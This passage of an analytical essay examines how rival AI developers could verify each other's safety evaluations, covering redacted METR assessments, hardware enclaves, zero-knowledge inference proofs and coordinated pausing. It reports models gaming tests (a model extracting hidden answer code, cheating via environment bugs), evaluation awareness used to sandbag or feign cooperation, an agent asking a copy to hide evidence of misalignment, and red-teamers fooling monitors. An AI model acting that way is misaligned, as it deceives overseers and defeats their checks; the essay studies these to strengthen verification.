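A rival that trusts METR learns from the November assessment that Anthropic's internal models are improving faster than its public ones suggest, and that more compute doesn't explain this. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. The rival can tell from this that Anthropic was still finishing new models around the time Amodei called for a joint slowdown, or after it. The training dates are better evidence of what Anthropic was doing than his call was, though they don't show that he broke a promise, since he had asked the companies to slow down together.

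The rival also knows that Anthropic has read the published version and expects its competitors to have read it. The headline finding, though not the reasons for it, is therefore close to common knowledge among them. The rival can't tell whether the true figure is closer to 1.3 or 3, what caused the acceleration, or whether its own researchers would have agreed with METR's reading of the evidence. METR also doesn't say that Anthropic passed anything, because it was estimating a rate of progress, not testing a model against a safety threshold.

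Readers can't easily judge how suspicious to be of the redactions. In the unravelling argument, A should assume the worst about anything B could reveal without a downside but doesn't. Here publication would have a downside, so Anthropic would have had reason to redact both alarming evidence and evidence that was merely valuable. thezvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes an even stronger case for acceleration. METR's table of redactions helps readers more than unmarked omissions would, but they still can't learn from it what they would have concluded from the evidence itself.

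The news could even make a joint pause harder. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast, a rival that waits alone for six months may fall twice as far behind. In the assurance game, doubling the loss from waiting alone from 3 to 6 raises how confident a company must be that the other will pause too, from 60 to 75 per cent. But faster progress may also make the danger more urgent, and if that doubled the value of a joint pause, the threshold would stay at 60 per cent. The redactions may keep rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, but rivals can still infer from the headline that there is probably something worth copying.

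Redaction can also prevent cooperation when the hidden evidence is reassuring. Suppose B's full audit would make A 80 per cent confident that B is safe and will pause, but the redacted version makes A only 55 per cent confident, so A goes ahead. B knows that the full evidence is good but also knows that A hasn't seen it, so B expects A to go ahead and does the same. If the full version would have led both to pause, B would have done better to publish it, as long as B would have gained more from the joint pause than it lost by publishing.

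B might instead let an evaluator whom A trusts read the full version and tell A how confident to be. A would have to accept the evaluator's judgement, as METR already asks its readers to do, but could at least choose the evaluator. Cryptographic proofs can sometimes establish a fact about hidden data without revealing the data. They are much less suited to the evidence in METR's assessment, which included interviews and internal analyses that even people with full access found hard to interpret.

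## Proving by hardware and cryptography which model was tested

A score on an automated test is easier to prove than a judgement about how fast a company is moving, because the score is the output of a computation. Someone loads a set of weights, asks the model a fixed list of questions, marks the answers with a program and adds up the marks. If B could prove that it ran this computation, A could rely on the score without taking B's word for it. B could do this with special hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, both of which depend on some simpler tools.

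### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash. B can therefore commit to its weights by publishing their hash.

A short secret can be guessed from its hash. If an evaluator published the hash of "pass mark: 70 per cent", anyone could hash all the likely pass marks and see which one matched. To prevent this, the evaluator can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and reveal both later.

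B can also commit to a million records at once and later reveal just one. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing each record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single code remains. To reveal one record, B publishes it along with about 20 of the intermediate codes. Anyone can then recompute the final code and check whether it matches the one B committed to.

A digital signature shows who made a statement. The signer creates it with a secret key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. Nobody without the secret key can forge a signed certificate or alter one undetected, but a signed certificate can still be false.

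### A computer that its owner cannot look into

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer. It encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or interfere with what is inside. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on using such tools to protect the company's model weights and its users' data.

Outsiders can also check what an enclave is running, through a process called remote attestation. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and software the enclave loads. It then signs these hashes, known as measurements, with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurements with those of software they have inspected.

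Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply this to safety tests. Their design is for a developer that won't show anyone its weights and an auditor that won't show the developer its questions. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, which consists of a dataset and the code that runs and marks it.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a new pair of encryption keys. It publishes an attestation that links the public key to that image.
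3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts its weights, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops the model's code and the auditor's code from tampering with anything else.
5. The enclave hashes the weights and the test. The hardware signs a statement linking these hashes to one overall result.
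6. The enclave publishes the result and the signed statement in a public log, then shuts down.

The weights and questions never appear in the log. A rival can check the hardware's signature, compare the model's hash with the one B committed to, and rebuild the software image from its published source to confirm that it gives the right measurement.

Later users of the model can also check that it is the one that was tested. A new enclave fetches the log entries, loads the model, and stops if the hash of the weights doesn't match the logged hash. Otherwise, it returns each answer with a signed statement linking the model, prompt, answer and test result. A user who gets a harmful answer can show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

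Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries, and conversations that might provoke toxic replies. They compressed the model to four bits per weight to fit it into memory, and compared it with an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Speed is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

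| | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of using a GPU, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. By their own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. A test of a million tokens would still cost only $58. Time is a bigger problem, since the test would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. The researchers expect enclaves on GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times. However, at the time of writing, such an enclave couldn't span several GPUs, and the largest models need more than one.

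The compression matters more for a safety certificate than the price. In the prototype's design, an enclave can compress the model and sign the hashes of both versions, so everyone knows the tested model came from the full one. But the full model may be more capable, so in a test for a dangerous ability, the compressed version could pass when the full one would fail.

### What A has to trust

A has to trust the maker of the hardware, because whoever controls the signing keys could sign a false attestation. This may be awkward if the maker is also a competitor, such as Google, which designs chips and develops models. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware and letting each party decide which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then leak the weights or the questions.

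Researchers have broken enclaves before. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that watched how encrypted memory changed, sent malicious interrupts to the processor, or interfered with how it addressed its memory. Once a flaw becomes public, others can stop accepting attestations from the vulnerable version. Until then, a company that knows about the flaw may be able to exploit it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's own security claims for its H100, a widely used GPU, don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. B would have plenty of opportunity for such an attack if the enclave were in its own data centre, so A should want the test run somewhere B doesn't control.

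A also has to trust the test code. The hardware signs the result of whatever program the auditor loaded, including one with a bug that passes every model. For example, when OpenAI tested Claude in 2025, an automated grader got some scores wrong, and an enclave would have signed those scores too. If the code has to stay secret, A would need someone it trusts to inspect the code before the test.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

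A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data that makes it true. B could use one to prove that a model with the committed weights gave a particular answer to a question. B can always produce a valid proof if the statement is true, and has only a negligible chance of doing so if it is false. The checker learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal.

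A can check a huge computation without repeating it, as an old method for checking matrix multiplication shows. Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose B claims that two grids X and Y, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiply to give Z. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way would take a billion small multiplications. Instead, A can pick a random column of numbers r and check whether X(Yr) = Zr, which takes about three million. If Z is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. B can't prepare for the check because it doesn't know r when it states Z.

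In this example, A sees all the numbers. In a zero-knowledge proof, B instead commits to its weights and intermediate results, and proves that these hidden numbers satisfy the equations that describe the model. The random challenges come from hashing what B has already committed to, so B can't choose convenient ones and A doesn't have to take part. Anyone can check the proof later. Short proofs of this kind are called zkSNARKs.

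*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied the technique to evaluations. The developer proves the model's outputs over a whole dataset and packages the proofs into an "evaluation attestation". This serves the same purpose as the enclave's signed statement, but A doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

The difficulty has been the amount of computing this takes. Rothblum writes on the blog of the proof company Succinct that, with the best general-purpose systems, proving a computation can take ten thousand to a million times as much work as doing it. Systems designed for language models do better, but in February 2026 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best as thousands of times slower than running the model. Researchers had already shown that the method could handle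 modern designs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of a DeepSeek model whose proofs stay the same size however large the computation.

### FlashProve

FlashProve, the prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, is much faster. Its developers tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

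| System | Model | Proving speed | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2025 preprint | Llama-3, 8 billion weights | 150 seconds per token | One processor core |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens | According to Anthropic |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | One H100; early results that outsiders could not rerun in August 2026 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | One H100; code is public |

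The figures for the preprint and Attestable (a company with no connection to *Attestable Audits*) come from noze, which warns that they aren't comparable because the models, hardware and conditions differ. The VerInf figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

According to Help Net Security, FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the same model with vLLM, a standard program for running language models.

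That would be very expensive for every conversation with a popular chatbot, but not for a safety test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each taking 1,024 tokens including the answer. One H100 could prove all the answers in about two hours and 40 minutes, and a rival could check the proofs in less than five hours on one machine. B could afford to do this for every major model.

FlashProve is more seriously limited by the kinds of test it can handle. Infobae reports that it works only with mixture-of-experts models and with texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The evaluations that matter most to A probably involve agents that work for hours and produce far more text than that. FlashProve also hides only the weights, not the model's architecture, which Anthropic keeps even from METR, so a company might refuse to use it on its best internal model. This version also doesn't prevent someone from timing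 the proofs, which could reveal information about the weights.

To check a proof, A needs the question and the answer as well as the commitment, so the questions can't be kept secret from A. This is fine for a public benchmark but not for a test about biological weapons. For such a test, an evaluator could check the proofs and sign the result, but A would then have to trust the evaluator. An enclave can keep both the weights and the questions secret.

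A mistake in the software could also let a false proof through. FlashProve's developers wrote one version of the checking program in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, and proved that it accepts only what it should. They haven't proved this for the faster version meant for everyday use, although the two versions agreed on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly, so people still need to compare them by hand.

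### Matching the tested model to the model in use

A certificate for one set of weights is weak evidence about a company that uses different ones. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want such proof, because it could reveal tampering by an employee or an intruder.

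The simplest check is to compare hashes, but any further training changes the hash, and a hash can't show whether B corrected a minor fault or trained the model for another month. If a certificate covered only one exact set of weights, B would need a new one after every update. Instructions, tools and filters can also change what a model does without changing its weights, so B should commit to those as well.

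B could prove a random sample of its answers instead of all of them. It would first use a Merkle tree to commit to a record of all its requests and answers, and only then learn which ones to prove. With FlashProve's overhead, proving one request in a hundred would roughly double the GPU time, while proving one in a thousand would add less than 10 per cent. If B used a different model for 1 per cent of its requests, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those requests.

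Rare substitutions are much harder to find. If B used the other model for only one request in a million, it would take about three million checks to have the same chance of catching it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a similar problem, in which a company alters a model's answers for one political party or even one person. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect. A would worry that a small team inside B was using a stronger model for research. The random checks would therefore have to cover internal requests, and someone would have to make sure that B's record included them all.

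Even an honest company can appear to fail these checks, because the same model may give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant figures rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that word may change too.

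FlashProve avoids this by using whole numbers and always choosing the most likely token. But companies normally run models with rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers found none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts some deviations, but it gives weaker assurance. B can therefore use FlashProve to prove that a test was run on the whole-number version, but this leaves some doubt about the version its staff use.

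Another approach compares the numbers computed inside the model, which should be close even if the final words differ. *TOPLOC* takes short fingerprints of these numbers. In the paper's experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without any false alarms, and it worked across different types of GPU. Activation-DiFR, a similar method in the research listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, detected almost perfectly from two output tokens whether a model had been compressed to four bits. A company trying to deceive a rival might still design a substitution that passes the check. The checker also has to run the genuine model for comparison, so the method needs an auditor or an enclave with access to the weights.

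*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that requires less computation than a full proof. The provider commits to a record of the model's intermediate calculations, and the checker inspects randomly chosen parts of it. As with spot checks on requests, this catches widespread cheating much more reliably than a single false step.

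### A protocol for two developers

Suppose A and B want to prove to each other, and to the public, that their best models have passed the same test. With enclaves, they could do it like this:

1. **Agree on the rules.** A, B and an evaluator publish the pass mark, the hardware and software they will use, a definition of "best model", and a deadline of noon on Friday. The enclaves will be in a data centre that neither company controls.
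2. **Commit to the test.** The evaluator lets a reviewer chosen by each company inspect the questions and marking program in confidence. It then puts a signed hash of them in a public log.
3. **Commit to the models.** A and B each put a signed hash of their model in the log, covering its weights, instructions and tools. Neither has seen the questions, and neither can now change its model to suit them.
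4. **Run the test.** Each company loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and the evaluator loads the encrypted test. The enclave stops if either hash differs from the log. Otherwise, it runs the whole test and signs a statement containing both hashes and the word "pass" or "fail".
5. **Publish the results.** The enclaves encrypt their statements for the evaluator, who puts both in the log at noon on Friday. A missing result counts as a failure.
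6. **Check the log.** A, B and anyone else can verify the signatures and hashes.

The protocol makes it hard for B to run the test repeatedly and report only its best result, because the evaluator has to encrypt the test again for each new enclave. If B expected to fail, it could still crash the test, but the log would then contain its model's hash without a result. Since everyone knows that a result is due, B can't withhold it and pretend that it ran no test.

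The log also needs protection. If it is a Merkle tree, anyone who has saved its latest code can tell if the operator later changes or deletes an entry. But a dishonest operator could show A a version with two passes and B a version with a failure. To prevent this, several outside organisations could sign the latest code, and A and B would accept only a version signed by all of them. A and B would then know they were looking at the same log. They wouldn't need to confirm to each other that they had read it, and the e-mail game is a good reason not to make their plans depend on such confirmations.

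If the companies didn't trust any chip maker, they could use zero-knowledge proofs for a short test instead. B would commit to its model, the evaluator would then give B the questions, and B would return its answers with proofs. B couldn't retrain the committed model to do better, but B would have seen the questions, so the evaluator would need new ones next time.

| Claim | What the enclave protocol establishes | What it leaves open |
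|---|---|---|
| Someone ran the evaluation, and ran all of it | An enclave ran the whole of the committed test | Flaws in the hardware or the enclave's software |
| The model in the evaluation is the model that matters | The model B committed to took the test | Whether B has a stronger model, or will use this one in a different form |
| The result is the one B states | The published result came from the committed marking program | Mistakes in that program |
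| The evaluation measures the danger | Nothing | The whole claim |
| A and B each know all this, and each knows that the other knows it | Both can see the same results at noon, and each knows that the other can | Whether each trusts the hardware and the test, and believes that the other does |

The possibility that B has a stronger model is the hardest to exclude with these tools, since B can leave it out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to look for one. Devices on a data centre's network would record what its computers send to each other, and the operator would commit to these records. Inspectors would then rerun random samples on isolated computers to tell training from ordinary use and check whether the data centre was running only approved models. B would have to let outsiders attach equipment throughout its data centres, which demands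 much more of B than putting a copy of one model in an enclave. The inspectors would also need to know about every data centre that B used.

This gap probably matters more to A than the remaining doubts about the hardware. Suppose A has passed and is satisfied that the test measures the danger. It sees a 2 per cent chance that B's attestation is false and a 20 per cent chance that B has a stronger, untested model. If it also thinks B is 95 per cent likely to hold back if neither is true, its probability that B is safe and will hold back is 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.74. A perfect attestation would raise this only to 0.76. Halving the chance of a hidden model instead would raise it to 0.84.

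## Whether a passed test shows that a system is safe

The estimate of 0.74 holds only if B's test measures the danger. If A thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that a model with B's result is safe, the estimate falls to just under 0.60, and A goes ahead. A holds back only if it is at least 81 per cent sure that a model that passes is safe. Signatures and proofs cannot provide that confidence, so even an authentic certificate can mislead.

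### One set of runs, three scores

A test result can depend heavily on the scoring rules, as it did in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out, and the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

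Suppose A and B had agreed that a model passes if its time horizon is below 50 hours, but had not agreed what to do about cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict with a 50-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Leave it out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail, but very uncertain |
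| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Fail |

Two honest certifiers could reach opposite verdicts from the same runs. The one who counted cheating as failure could even be confident, since the whole interval is below the limit.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. In a test for dangerous abilities, this rule makes a model look less capable the more it cheats, so it passes more easily. Counting cheating as success can make a model look too capable, because it may get credit for a long task after finding a shortcut. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so A and B would have to specify the wording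 too.

The choice of rule would also affect how a rival judged OpenAI's position. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. The result on a certificate based on the time-horizon test alone should have been "inconclusive". A and B could agree that a model passes only if it passes under every scoring rule they consider reasonable. They would then get more inconclusive results, and would have to decide in advance how to treat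 them.

### Thresholds that people interpret differently

Agreeing on a score may not settle whether a model has passed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached its early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A LessWrong summary quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as two years of progress in one. In its November review, METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold but still agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

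These two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time it reaches this point, and to monitor all of its own AI development. But a certificate that the risk is low would have been easier to justify than a certificate that the models are below the threshold. If B tells A only that an evaluator supported its safety claims, A doesn't know which of these claims the evaluator accepted.

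A numerical threshold can also be hard to apply. By Anthropic's own index, its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast in October as between March 2024 and October 2025, just short of the threshold of a doubling. But if AI was already making research 10 per cent faster in that earlier period, progress in October was about 2.1 times the rate without AI, which is over the threshold. If instead only the part of the recent speed-up caused by AI counts, and AI caused 80 per cent of it, the 1.9 drops to about 1.7.

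thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that the threshold looked as if Anthropic had already crossed it. She had read METR's assessment of the acceleration, which included newer evidence than the August report, so not all of her disagreement with Anthropic need be about what the threshold means.

Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A rival that compared it with the previous report might wrongly assume that the thresholds were the same in both. The problem is greater between companies. OpenAI has its own High and Critical thresholds for self-improvement, so OpenAI and Anthropic could both truthfully say they were below their thresholds while having models of very different strength.

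An evaluator may also agree with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, but it found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had cited a staff survey with too small a sample and counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

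Other reviews involve less checking. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. A rival told that METR did a review should ask whether METR examined the model, the company's argument, or both.

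### What a test of the finished model misses

A safety test run just before release may come too late, even if the model clearly passes. Apollo Research argued on 29 September 2026 that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. During that time, a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt the training of its successor.

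A developer can give a model new permissions after it passes a test. This matters for a joint pause because developers A and B would keep using their existing models during the pause. Suppose B's model passes in March, and in April B lets it launch its own experiments and edit training code. The weights are the same, so their hash still matches the certificate, but the evaluator never tested what the model does with those permissions.

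Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. METR tested some of these procedures at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent weeks playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring this way. That conclusion depends on models planning in text that monitors can read. A certificate for B's monitoring should include this condition, because the certificate could become invalid when B adopts a new model, even if the monitors stay the same.

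Some tests are too short to show how a model behaves in normal use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a 13 November Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests may miss real-world behaviour. A model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user gradually changes the context.

A pass also provides little evidence about the next model. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A certificate for B's present model is therefore better evidence that the two companies can safely wait than that either can safely start its next training run.

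### Models that recognise a test

All evaluation assumes that behaviour in a test is evidence of behaviour in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that this may not hold for more advanced systems, because a system with its own objectives may act differently when it expects to be evaluated. It gives an early example in which Claude 3.7 recognised a test and decided against misbehaving.

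Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might use it to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, or to appear more cooperative in a test of behaviour than it really is. B could then pass either test without anyone at B being dishonest.

Rough measurements so far suggest that models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate of recognition at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. He also reported that models did more covert harm when researchers reduced their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. Awareness therefore seems to make test results look better than they should. In June 2026, METR saw "substantial situational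 awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, and in its August report Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Counts based on models' written reasoning will miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that B's model is dangerous, and that safe models always pass the test. A dangerous model always passes if it recognises the test, and passes 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't.

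| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 28% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 82% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, A learns nothing from the pass. A also has to estimate the figures in the first column, which B may not know either.

A better test result can be a reason to worry. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR thinks an ordinary test before release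 can't settle whether a model has improved or only become better at hiding misbehaviour, because telling the difference requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals. O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable to people. An embedded evaluator could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. If the two differed, A should trust the logs more. But serious misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in a few months of logs.

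### When every developer takes the same test

A shared test makes it easier for one developer to interpret another's result, because it has seen how its own model did on the same questions. It also lets evaluators correct everyone's results together. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon tasks in January, it re-estimated the figures for 14 models, and most of the new figures were within the earlier margins of error. But a flaw in a shared test can mislead every developer at once.

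Suppose companies A and B each have a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous model, and any test has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every model pass. A test without the flaw catches every dangerous model. If the companies use different tests with unrelated flaws, the chance that both models are dangerous and both pass is 1 in 10,000. If they share a test, it is 1 in 1,000. The chance that only B's model is dangerous and passes is almost the same in both cases, so A has little selfish reason to object to sharing a test. The difference matters more to everyone else, who would face two dangerous models that both companies thought were safe.

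METR's own suite has a weakness of this kind. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so results in that range are unstable for any company's model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it handling much shorter tasks in real work. If he is right, time horizons overstate what models can do, and developers relying on them would tend to see danger too early. This error is less harmful than missing danger, but it could still prevent a joint pause, because A has no reason to wait if it wrongly thinks that B has failed.

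It would help to give each model two tests, one common to all the developers and one of a different design. In the example, a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing one test but only a 1 per cent chance of passing two tests whose flaws are unrelated. In practice, the flaws may be related, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other. The second test should therefore differ in more than its questions, for example by examining training records.

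Sharing an evaluator involves a similar trade-off. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can build expertise in detecting scheming and apply it at several developers. They would also bring the same blind spots to each developer, which is a reason for A and B each to use at least one evaluator that the other doesn't.

### Evidence first, or certificates first

If the tests are this uncertain, certifying them may be premature. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, makes this argument about verification and auditing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She also says that companies' claims about this are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

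Anthropic's August report illustrates the first problem. It breaks its case into numbered claims, but one of them is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An auditor could criticise the reasoning behind that claim but would struggle to say what finding would prove it false.

Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk and look for creative ways to test them, instead of checking a finished safety case. They would then publish as much of the evidence as possible so other scientists could reach their own conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but would depend much less on their judgement.

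She expects detailed publication to create common knowledge between companies. To work towards shared standards, one company needs to know what another does in enough detail to try it on its own systems. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for rivals to share such details privately, so they learn mostly from each other's publications, which are rarely detailed enough. Fuller publication would also bring in outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed, and would let people judge the evaluators. An overly friendly evaluator is easier to detect if it gives a full account of its methods than if it gives only a verdict.

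Some narrow claims, though, are already precise enough to certify. An auditor can establish that a particular model took a particular test, that the company reported every run, or that a monitor was on throughout March. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) goes further and sets out the four claims about subversion that Apollo is now assessing at OpenAI. Apollo thinks developers must be able to make these claims confidently to continue safely. In making them, a company would see what evidence it lacks, so certification could encourage the research that Cotra wants.

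Full publication may never happen, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's acceleration assessment suggest. But an auditor can examine secret material and report only a conclusion, which would give developer A something to act on before its next training run.

Cotra could answer that METR's assessment shows the drawback of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the published version was "missing too much". But Cotra also accepts that publication has limits. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

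Her argument is strongest against a certificate that B's model is safe, because that claim depends on disputed judgements at every step. It is much weaker against a certificate of what happened in a test. Some of Apollo's claims fall between the two. For example, before an auditor can confirm that "strong evaluations" do not elicit subversion, someone must decide which evaluations are strong. For claims like these, A should want both the auditor's verdict and as much of the evidence as B can safely publish.

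### What a modest certificate could say

A certificate could avoid most of these problems by claiming less. It could state:

- which model took the test and when, and which instructions, tools and permissions it had;
- which version of the test the evaluator used, how many runs it made and how long it had;
- when the parties fixed the threshold, and the result under each scoring rule, with a margin of error;
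- how often the model's reasoning showed that it had recognised a test;
- what the evaluator took on trust from the developer;
- which assumptions connect the result to the danger;
- what would make the certificate lapse, such as further training or new permissions.

Evaluators often leave out their assumptions. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 reports they examined acknowledged some limitations, but only 12 stated any assumptions. A could know every limitation of B's test and still not know why the evaluator thought a low score meant less danger.

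For GPT-5.6 Sol, such a certificate would have listed all three time horizons and described the test as inconclusive. For Anthropic's July models, it would have reported METR's views of the risk and of the threshold separately, and neither certificate would have stated that a model was safe.

A would still have to decide how likely it is that a model with that result is safe. If A thought the chance was 70 per cent, below the 81 per cent it needs, a more secure certificate for the same test would not change its decision. A would need a better test, or enough of the evidence to change its mind about this test.

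## What developers do once results are known

Even if A and B trust each other's test results, they still need a plan for what each will do next. In the running example, they hold back only if both pass, because waiting achieves little once one of them has a dangerous model. In the most developed proposal for a joint pause, by contrast, everyone stops when a model fails.

### Coordinated pausing

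Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett made that proposal in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
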